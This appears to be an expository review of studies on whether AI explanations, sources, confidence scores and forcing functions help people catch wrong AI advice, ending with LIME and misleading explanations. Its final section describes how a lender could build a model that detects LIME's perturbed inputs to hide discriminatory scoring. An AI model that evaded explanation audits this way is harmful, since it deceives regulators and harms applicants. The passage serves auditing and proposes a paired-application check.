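The effect of explanations varied widely between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another experiment of this kind could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. The lowest effect on their list came from a task in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw the program's advice with a rule explaining it were right 60% of the time, against 64% for those who saw the advice alone. The highest came from a task in which people chose insulin doses. Those who saw similar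 examples with the advice were right 73% of the time, against 65% with advice alone, but only 15 people saw the examples. In the insulin experiment, people who saw explanations also followed the program's advice more often, whether or not it was right.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked the broader question of whether people and AI perform better together than alone. They analysed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

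Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, since they mostly compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and these may have differed in many other ways.

Performance did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study in which people did two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with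 the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the users who most need explanations to spot the AI's mistakes may be the least able to use them.

### Explanations written by language models

Haag's three kinds of explanation do not include the written reasons that language models give, and Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis predates ChatGPT. Two sets of experiments from 2026 provide some evidence on these written reasons.

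In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one half of the experiment and a heat map from a different program in the other. The researchers told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time and paid them for each correct answer.

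| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. The explanation had the same effect whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was 34% both before and after they read the explanation.

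The sample is small, and the design may hide some of the benefit of explanations. The students saw an explanation only after they had considered the AI's answer and made a decision, which they may have been reluctant to change. No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra look may have caused some of the rise in confidence.

A second experiment avoids both problems. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups, and each student answered every puzzle once. One group had no help, one saw only the AI's answers, and the other three also saw a written explanation, a heat map or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Students without help were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups that saw the AI's answers scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

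In their third experiment, however, explanations helped a great deal. Eighty students answered ten questions from the US law school admission test with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations led them to follow more of the right answers and correct more of the wrong ones. With explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, students scored only 55.5%.

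This is the strongest evidence here for the supporters' view, but the experiment had only 20 students in each group and ten questions. The article also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, which is probably a copying mistake. The experiment doesn't show why its result differed from the one with visual puzzles, because the model, the explanations and the task all changed at once. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to use when the problem itself is written. A reader can check each step of such an argument against the text of the question, but has to translate a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes.

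Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a larger experiment and registered their hypotheses in advance. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals. Each saw 16 advertisements with photographs and technical details, along with advice from a language model, GPT-5.1. The advice was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

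Half the participants saw written explanations of the advice. The researchers also varied whether people saw only the AI's overall verdict or also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Explanations raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the overall verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was just large enough to be statistically significant on the planned one-sided test.

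The table below compares this experiment with the one on law school questions. The figures for the cars combine the groups with and without separate verdicts.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school questions, advice alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law school questions, with AI's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Used cars, advice alone | 69.9% | 40.0% | 62.4% |
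| Used cars, with AI's explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% | 65.4% |

Explanations improved accuracy in both experiments, but in different ways. On the law school questions, accuracy rose by 24 points, 16 from following right advice more often and 8 from correcting wrong advice more often. In the car experiment, people followed right advice more often, which added about 3.5 points. They also corrected wrong advice slightly less often, which took away about 0.6 points, though this change was too small to be statistically reliable. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them tell when it was wrong.

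People also treated irrelevant information as reassuring. The AI was designed to be right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was correct. Yet showing them verdicts that agreed reduced the share of wrong advice they corrected from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them conflicting verdicts made no difference. Both verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement would be weak confirmation even in ordinary use.

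### Disputes over measuring appropriate reliance

Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that are correct. By this measure, someone who accepted every one of the system's verdicts without reading it would have scored 75%, higher than the average of any group in the experiment. They therefore also report separately how often people accepted correct verdicts and how often they rejected wrong ones, and found that the gain came from people agreeing with the system more often.

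Meta-analyses can seldom separate better judgement from greater agreement with the system. Haag had to use accuracy as his measure because it was what the studies had in common. An average effect of 0.09 could therefore reflect either one, since agreeing more often with a system that is usually right also raises accuracy.

Researchers who measure reliance directly disagree about which decisions to count. Suppose a system gives correct advice on 80 questions. A user would have answered 60 of them correctly on her own, and she answers 76 correctly after seeing the advice. If all 80 questions count, she followed correct advice 95% of the time, but on 60 of them the advice only confirmed what she already thought. If only the 20 questions she first got wrong count, she followed correct advice on 16, or 80%. The stricter measure is closer to what reliance means, but it requires people to answer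 before they see the advice. Many users never do this in practice, and committing to an answer may make them less willing to change it.

Raees and Papangelis sorted the 22 studies in their review by how they defined appropriate reliance. Two definitions had ten studies each, and a third had two. They found no agreed way to measure it. Seven studies reported that an intervention, such as an explanation, had improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it had made it worse, and six found no clear effect. As long as studies use different measures, nobody can tell how much of this disagreement comes from differences in how people behaved and how much from differences in how the studies calculated reliance.

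### Who takes part, and for how long

In 20 of those 22 studies, the participants were novices in the subject of the task. Many experiments on AI advice recruit students or people who do short tasks online for pay. A radiologist might get more from an explanation than these participants do, because she knows what a sensible reason for a diagnosis looks like. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars corrected more of the wrong advice. But Vaccaro and colleagues, whose collection included experiments with doctors, found no significant difference in results between types of participant. Few studies of explanations have tested experts on their own work, so it remains unclear whether experts benefit more.

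Most experiments are also short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined what opportunities to learn participants had in the 74 articles that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. In the typical study, people attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies told any participants the correct answer after each case. An earlier survey of 124 studies found only six that did.

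Participants in the used-car experiment likewise could not discover that agreement between the verdicts was meaningless. Haag's meta-analysis is even less informative about learning, because he excluded 19 reports in which participants saw no explanation during the task. In some of these, people saw an explanation only after answering, to help them do better on the next case.

### The case for learning

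Some bad explanations are easy to recognise, like the heat map that highlighted healthy skin, but many are not. A loan officer may notice that a program's explanations sometimes mention the applicant's postcode, but she can't know whether the program's advice is less reliable in those cases until she has seen how a number of the loans turned out.

Berger and colleagues found some evidence that feedback makes explanations more useful. They compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone, so a positive number means they did better together.

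| | Explanations | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | Yes | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | Yes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. On this view, earlier researchers concluded that explanations don't work after testing them on people who had no chance to learn how to use them.

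The idea is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak. The positive estimate rests on 24 of the 370 results in the collection, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues say their findings are correlational and that only new experiments can show cause and effect.

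Their measure also doesn't show whether explanations help, because people and AI can do better together than apart without the explanations contributing anything. This happened in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, where explanations did not improve scores even though participants received feedback after every review. Feedback was therefore not enough to make the explanations useful, at least over the 50 reviews each person read.

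Fifty cases may be too few for a user to learn whether a flawed explanation is a sign of a wrong answer. In the earlier dermatology example, 12 of every 100 explanations had a visible flaw, and 8 of those 12 belonged to wrong answers. In a typical experiment of 30 cases, a user would see three or four flawed explanations, two or three of them for wrong answers. Even with perfect feedback, she could hardly tell whether the flaw mattered. After 1,000 cases she would have seen about 120 flawed explanations, 80 of them for wrong answers, and could easily see the pattern. A doctor or a fraud investigator might see that many cases in a few months, but almost no participant in an experiment does.

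Explanations could also become less useful over time. A person who has read hundreds of similar explanations, nearly all for correct answers, may stop reading them.

Learning also depends on the feedback a job provides. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn well when it is prompt and accurate and badly when it is late or unreliable. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a loan officer may wait years for a borrower to default and never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. If explanations help only people who get good feedback, they may do little for loan officers, even though lending is one of the fields where the law most clearly requires explanations.

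### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would vary explanations and feedback separately, with people who do the task for a living, over several weeks. Radiologists, for instance, could assess old scans for which later biopsies have established the diagnosis, so that researchers could give the correct answer at once. All of them would see the same program's advice and its confidence score. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

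- advice alone
- advice with explanations
- advice with feedback after each case
- advice with both explanations and feedback

At 20 scans a day, each radiologist would assess 600 in six working weeks. In a final week, everyone would assess new scans without feedback, and the researchers would count how often each group followed correct advice and how often it followed wrong advice. They could add a group that saw feedback and empty explanations, to check whether any benefit came from the explanations' content.

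If the experiment simply compared two groups, it would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.09. No hospital could supply that many radiologists. Having each person judge hundreds of cases would reduce the number needed by making individual scores more precise. Researchers could also reasonably look only for effects big enough to make explanations worth providing. By comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated that their experiment with 240 people could reliably detect overall gains of 3.7 points or more.

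The important comparison is between the two groups that received feedback. If the group that also saw explanations rejected more wrong advice and still followed as much of the right advice, then explanations help people who have had time to learn from them, and Schemmer's and Haag's averages would describe beginners. If the two groups did equally well, the hospital should give its staff feedback and could drop the explanations without losing accuracy. If radiologists with explanations followed more of both the right and the wrong advice even after six weeks of feedback, the critics would be right about that system, and more practice would be unlikely to help.

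## What helps a user notice a wrong answer?

On average, explanations add little to a system's advice, but they help a lot in some experiments and do harm in others. To explain this difference, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a person's decision to the extent that it lets her check whether the answer is correct. Checking has to be easier for her than solving the problem herself, because otherwise she might as well ignore the explanation.

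### Mazes and loans

Suppose a program outputs "yes" when a user asks whether there is a way through a maze. If she sees only that answer, she has to believe it or solve the maze herself. If the program also draws the path, she can check within seconds whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is fast.

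A loan officer's program recommends a loan and shows her how heavily it weighted the applicant's income, debts and missed payments. She can't tell from these weights whether the applicant will repay. To judge that, she has to assess the application herself, much as she would without the explanation. Even then she can't be sure, because repayment also depends on things nobody knows yet, such as whether the applicant will lose his job.

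Highlighting part of a source text can help a reader check one answer but not another. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a program gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that confirms it, which is all the reader needs. In another, a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. Further down, the reviewer calls the film terrible, but someone who reads only the highlighted words will accept the wrong answer.

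Fok and Weld think that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If a program found the exit of a maze by one method and drew the path by another, the path would still lead out. A large model's weights, by contrast, may be a perfectly faithful explanation that no user can check. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations help developers find faults and help users learn over time what a system can do.

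One paper sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In the 24 tasks where verification was judged impossible, people and AI together outperformed either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations. In the five tasks where verification was possible, people and AI together outperformed either alone every time.

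This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. They classified written arguments about law school test questions as explanations that don't allow verification, which now looks doubtful because such arguments raised students' scores by 24 points in Cohen and colleagues' later experiment.

Verification can also be partial. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the user knows that this path is wrong, but there may be another way out. The explanation keeps her from accepting an unsupported answer, but it doesn't save her any time because she still has to solve the maze.

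Even a very poor system is useful if its user can always tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels 80% of images correctly by herself. Her AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let her recognise its correct answers. She accepts those and labels the other images herself, so she gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

Fok and Weld also use the loan example to object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose two applicants have identical records and the officer approves both on the program's recommendation, but one repays and the other defaults. The usual definition counts her reliance as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although she could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she followed the program when it was more likely than she was to be right. This is fairer to the officer,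 but it requires researchers to estimate who was more likely to be right, whereas under the usual definition they can count how many wrong answers people followed. The objection also has less force for mazes and factual questions, which have a correct answer at the time of the decision.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

An explanation that allows checking is useful only to people who check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, often without being aware of it. In simplified form, a user checks an answer when

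*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and *d* is the chance that checking would let her correct a wrong answer. *L* is the loss she would suffer from a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking corrects 90% of its errors, and a user earns 50 cents for each right answer. Checking then gains her 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents on average. If she values her time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute, a check is worth up to 27 seconds of her time. Checking the answer to a maze might take her two minutes if she has to solve it herself but only 15 seconds if the AI draws a path she can trace, so she will check only if it draws the path. If a right answer earned her one cent, a check would be worth about half a second, and she wouldn't check even with the path.

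The inequality also suggests why explanations can do harm. A drawn path lowers *c*, but a fluent paragraph may mainly lower the user's estimate of *q*, so she checks less even though the answer is no more reliable.

Two consequences are worrying for anyone who counts on users to catch errors. First, *L* is the user's own loss. A clerk who wrongly refuses someone a benefit may lose nothing, however much the applicant suffers. Second, *q* falls as systems improve. If the AI in the example were wrong only 1% of the time, a check would be worth less than half a cent, or just over a second of her time. She could reasonably stop checking, and nearly all the remaining errors would get through.

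Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a path to that exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, showing people the path made no clear difference to how often they followed wrong recommendations, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path followed fewer wrong recommendations. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than the recommendation alone, presumably because people had to work through them step by step.

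People also followed fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. Out of a possible 100 credits, they valued a drawn path about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

The researchers also tried making errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong recommendation. But marking errors this way requires a program that can detect the illegal move, and a developer who has one would do better to use it to reject the path before a user sees it.

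The mazes were close to the best possible case for explanations, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw and no right answer did. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations and acknowledge that real systems don't provide them. Some participants also enjoyed the mazes, and a benefits clerk may not have that reason to check an answer.

### Links and contradictions in a chatbot's answers

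A chatbot can give supporting details for a factual answer and link to its sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants accepted it in nine of those cases.

Participants who caught errors had often looked at a source. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT's answer was based on the wrong board size. One participant accepted it at first, then found the mistake by checking the sources.

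In the main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time. Participants didn't know this and received no feedback.

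The first two columns of figures below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The other two are calculated from these, the last on the assumption that people would behave the same way if Theta were right 90% of the time.

| Participants saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
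|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations led people to follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of the reduction in wrong answers followed.

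Even so, sources alone are not always the best choice. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, sources with an explanation would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone whenever Theta was right more than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots people use today are probably right much more often than that on ordinary factual questions. A designer would then have to choose between more correct decisions overall and fewer accepted errors, depending on how much harm an error does.

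Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on all four occasions when they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. Even those who opened a source accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. Participants chose for themselves whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

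Links can affect people who don't open them. Some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. Judging answers this way is sensible only if sources are usually good. Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and they warn that fake or broken links might make people trust wrong answers more.

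Participants also followed an answer less often when its explanation contradicted itself, 69.7% of the time compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share only half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way.

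A difference of almost 14 points is substantial, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions or assigned them at random, and the three questions where they appeared may have been easier for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a harmless slip would make people reject correct answers.

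The questions were also unusually hard, because Kim and colleagues chose ones that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When answers came with neither an explanation nor sources, participants followed wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. People who know something about a subject might catch more errors.

### Evidence on the same page

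If people ignore links because opening them takes effort, they should read more when the evidence is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Without leaving the page, they could also open two texts on which the AI had based its verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

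One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, most people (64%) opened both texts for every claim, and only three never opened any.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
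| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how often they used the verdicts, but people who saw explanations read less of the evidence. The explanations mostly summarised the texts, so they seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions noticeably better or worse. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can also see the evidence.

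That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because all three groups had it. Participants could also reject a verdict by choosing "do more research" and moving on, whereas a journalist would then have to do the research. This probably made them more willing to reject verdicts of both kinds, so their figures can't be compared with those for Theta, where people had to commit to an answer.

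In early trials of the study, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. Reading the evidence may be an excellent way to avoid the AI's mistakes, but someone who reads all of it saves no time by using the AI. To be useful, the system has to find the few sentences that show whether the claim is true, like the one about Einstein's birthplace.

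### Stating how sure the system is

A confidence score can show users which answers to check. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and marks 30 as doubtful. If 14 of those 30 are wrong, the chance of an error is 47% for a doubtful answer and 9% for any other. With the same 50-cent reward and value of time as before, it is worth spending up to 63 seconds checking a doubtful answer but only about 12 checking any other.

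Certainty scores help users notice wrong answers only if the scores are informative. In Warren and colleagues' experiment they were not, because the researchers chose claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Participants had no way to find this out, and they used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support for people making decisions about meals for diabetes management, with 108 participants in groups of 18. Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw confidence levels, but not in the group whose AI asked questions to make them reflect. Groups of 18 are too small to rule out a useful effect of the questions. The article also contradicts itself about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy, so its comparisons need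 repeating.

A system can also express doubt in words. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance. Such phrases are easy to read, but two users may take "fairly sure" to mean different things. They are also no more informative than the confidence estimate behind them.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them. In the first, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their decision. In the second they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

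The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Everyone who saw its suggestions also saw explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of the obstacles, not of the explanations. The figures below are for picking the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With a forcing function |
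|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people caught more of the AI's mistakes but followed less of its good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions it got right. The three designs did not differ significantly.

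Chen and colleagues' experiment gives another reason not to expect too much from having people answer first. All participants answered each question alone before seeing the AI's answer. In 203 cases the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 94 of these the person switched to a wrong answer. A first answer gives people something to compare with the AI's, but they may still trust the AI's answer over their own.

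Forcing functions also slow users down, and users like them less. An employee who handles 200 cases a day would spend 100 minutes waiting if each suggestion took 30 seconds to appear. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that these participants performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would probably reject the most protective one.

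### Evidence for and against

Forcing functions still end with a recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that for some decisions the system shouldn't give one. He compares two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

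A doctor using a system like Prudence would enter a diagnosis she was considering and see which findings supported it and which counted against it, and could then try another. Miller argues that this suits how experts think, since they quickly form a few hypotheses and then look for evidence for or against each one. A recommendation can fix their attention on one hypothesis too early, and an explanation that only defends the recommendation makes this worse.

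One way to build such a system uses the weight of evidence, a standard measure from statistics. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *e*, it is

log [*P*(*e* given *h*) / *P*(*e* given not *h*)]

Suppose an irregular border occurs in 60% of cancerous moles and 20% of harmless ones. It is three times as likely in a cancerous mole, so the logarithm of that ratio, which is the finding's weight, is positive and the finding supports cancer. A regular border occurs in the other 40% of cancerous moles and 80% of harmless ones. It is half as likely in a cancerous mole, so its weight is negative and the finding counts against cancer. If the findings are independent of one another for both kinds of mole, the doctor can add up their weights.

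Miller's article contains no experiment, but he and his colleagues later tested a system based on this measure. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that people made more accurate decisions with this system, and relied less on the AI, than when they saw a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. Forcing functions, by contrast, didn't improve accuracy overall.

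The proposal has limits that Miller partly accepts. He recommends it for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about, so it would not suit a clerk with 200 cases a day. The proposal also gives up most of the benefit of a system that is much more accurate than its users, who may weigh its evidence badly. The evidence can also be wrong or one-sided. A language model can write a persuasive case for almost any hypothesis, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people did no better when they also saw the case for the AI's second choice. That AI still recommended an answer, though, so the result doesn't refute Miller's proposal.

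### Testing the designs at work

These experiments can't show which design would work best in an office or a hospital. Researchers need plenty of errors to study, so the AI was wrong 20% of the time in the maze experiments, 25% in the meal experiment and 50% in the Theta experiment. If a workplace system is wrong 2% of the time, its users have much less reason to check its answers, and a design that worked in an hour-long experiment may stop working once they learn how rarely the system is wrong.

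A good place for a trial would be an insurance office whose staff use a language model to decide whether a policy covers a claim. The policy's wording settles most such questions, and senior assessors could establish the right answers afterwards. Researchers would randomly assign each employee to one of five versions of the system: the answer alone, the answer with a link to the policy, with the relevant clause quoted beside it, or with a confidence score, and a version that asks for the employee's own decision first. Over three months or more, they would record how many wrong answers each group followed, how many right ones it rejected, and how long each case took.

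The trial would have to be large because errors would be rare. Suppose staff who see only the answer follow 60% of wrong answers, and a better design reduces this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 170 wrong answers in each group. At an error rate of 2%, that means 8,500 claims per group, and more if some employees are much more careful than others. Researchers could save time by planting errors, but staff who noticed them might start checking more often than usual.

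If quoting the clause led staff to accept fewer errors without slowing them down, Fok and Weld's account would have passed a serious test. If staff gradually stopped reading the quotations, the office could try rewarding them for catching errors, as the inequality suggests.

The office could also use the results to estimate how much staff time the slower designs take for each error they prevent. Suppose asking staff to decide first adds 30 seconds per claim and reduces the share of errors they accept from 60% to 45%. Over 8,500 claims, the office would spend about 71 hours to avoid about 25 errors, or nearly three hours per error. That would be time well spent if each error left a family without the money to repair its house, but far too long if each concerned a lost umbrella.

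## Are the explanations users receive accurate and understandable?

Users can check some explanations themselves, as when an insurance clerk compares a quoted clause with the policy it comes from. A loan applicant who reads that two missed payments lowered her score can't do this, because only the bank can rerun its program with those missed payments removed. She has to rely on the bank to describe its program correctly, and she has to understand the description. Someone has to experiment on the system to find out whether an explanation is faithful, and try the explanation on its intended readers to find out whether they understand it.

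### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME is a post-hoc method: it explains a model from the outside, after the model has made its prediction. Suppose a bank uses it to explain an applicant's risk score. LIME runs the bank's model on many altered copies of the application, then fits the resulting scores with a simple formula in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit. The fit gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the real application.

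Let *f*(*i*) be the bank's score for copy *i*, *g*(*i*) the formula's score and *w*(*i*) the copy's weight. Among formulas simple enough to read, LIME looks for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over all copies of *w*(*i*) × [*f*(*i*) − *g*(*i*)]²

The formula therefore matches the model best for applicants like her and may be far off for others. It can also mislead people about her own case, because it must treat each feature's effect as a straight line. Suppose the bank's model adds (age − 45)²/10 points to an applicant's risk score, which is 40 points at age 25 or 65 and none at 45. The best straight line around age 45 is nearly flat, so LIME would give her age almost no weight. This is correct for small changes in her age, but she would be wrong to conclude that the bank ignores age.

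LIME also chooses the copies at random, so its results can change from one run to the next. Suppose it used only three copies, weighted them equally and changed only her age. With copies aged 35, 45 and 50, the best-fitting line falls by about 0.6 points a year, so the explanation would be that being older lowers the risk. With copies aged 40, 45 and 55, the line rises by the same amount, so the explanation would be that being older raises it. LIME uses far more copies than this, which makes such swings smaller, but *Explainability* still describes its results as often unstable.

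Afroogh and colleagues object more generally to explaining one model with another. If a simple formula reproduced everything an opaque model does, people could read the formula instead, and the model would no longer be opaque. So either the formula differs from the model, or nobody knows whether it does. This is a good argument against expecting an explanation to be both simple and complete, but an applicant seldom needs a complete one. The statement that her score would have been 30 points better without the missed payments can be exactly right, and the bank can confirm it by rerunning the model.

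### True statements that mislead

Even an accurate explanation can mislead. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a woman a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it if she had earned more than $3,000, had been in her job ten years longer and had asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. A decision usually has several correct counterfactual explanations, so whoever chooses which one to give can leave out the one that matters most.

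Martens and colleagues also point out that "why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy?" A model may use a fact that correlates with failure to repay without causing it. A faithful explanation would then name that fact, and the applicant might wrongly infer that changing it would make her a better risk.

A dishonest lender could even build a system that makes LIME produce misleading explanations. LIME's altered copies often contain combinations that no real applicant has, such as a 22-year-old who has worked for the same employer for 30 years. The lender could write a program that detects such combinations and scores them by income alone, but rejects real applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If most of the copies were unrealistic, LIME's formula would fit the income rule, and the explanation would mention only income.

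In 2020, Slack and colleagues and, separately, Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote about explanations that hide a model's bias. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination should therefore not depend on the lender's explanations. She could instead run the lender's system on pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or neighbourhood, and compare the decisions.

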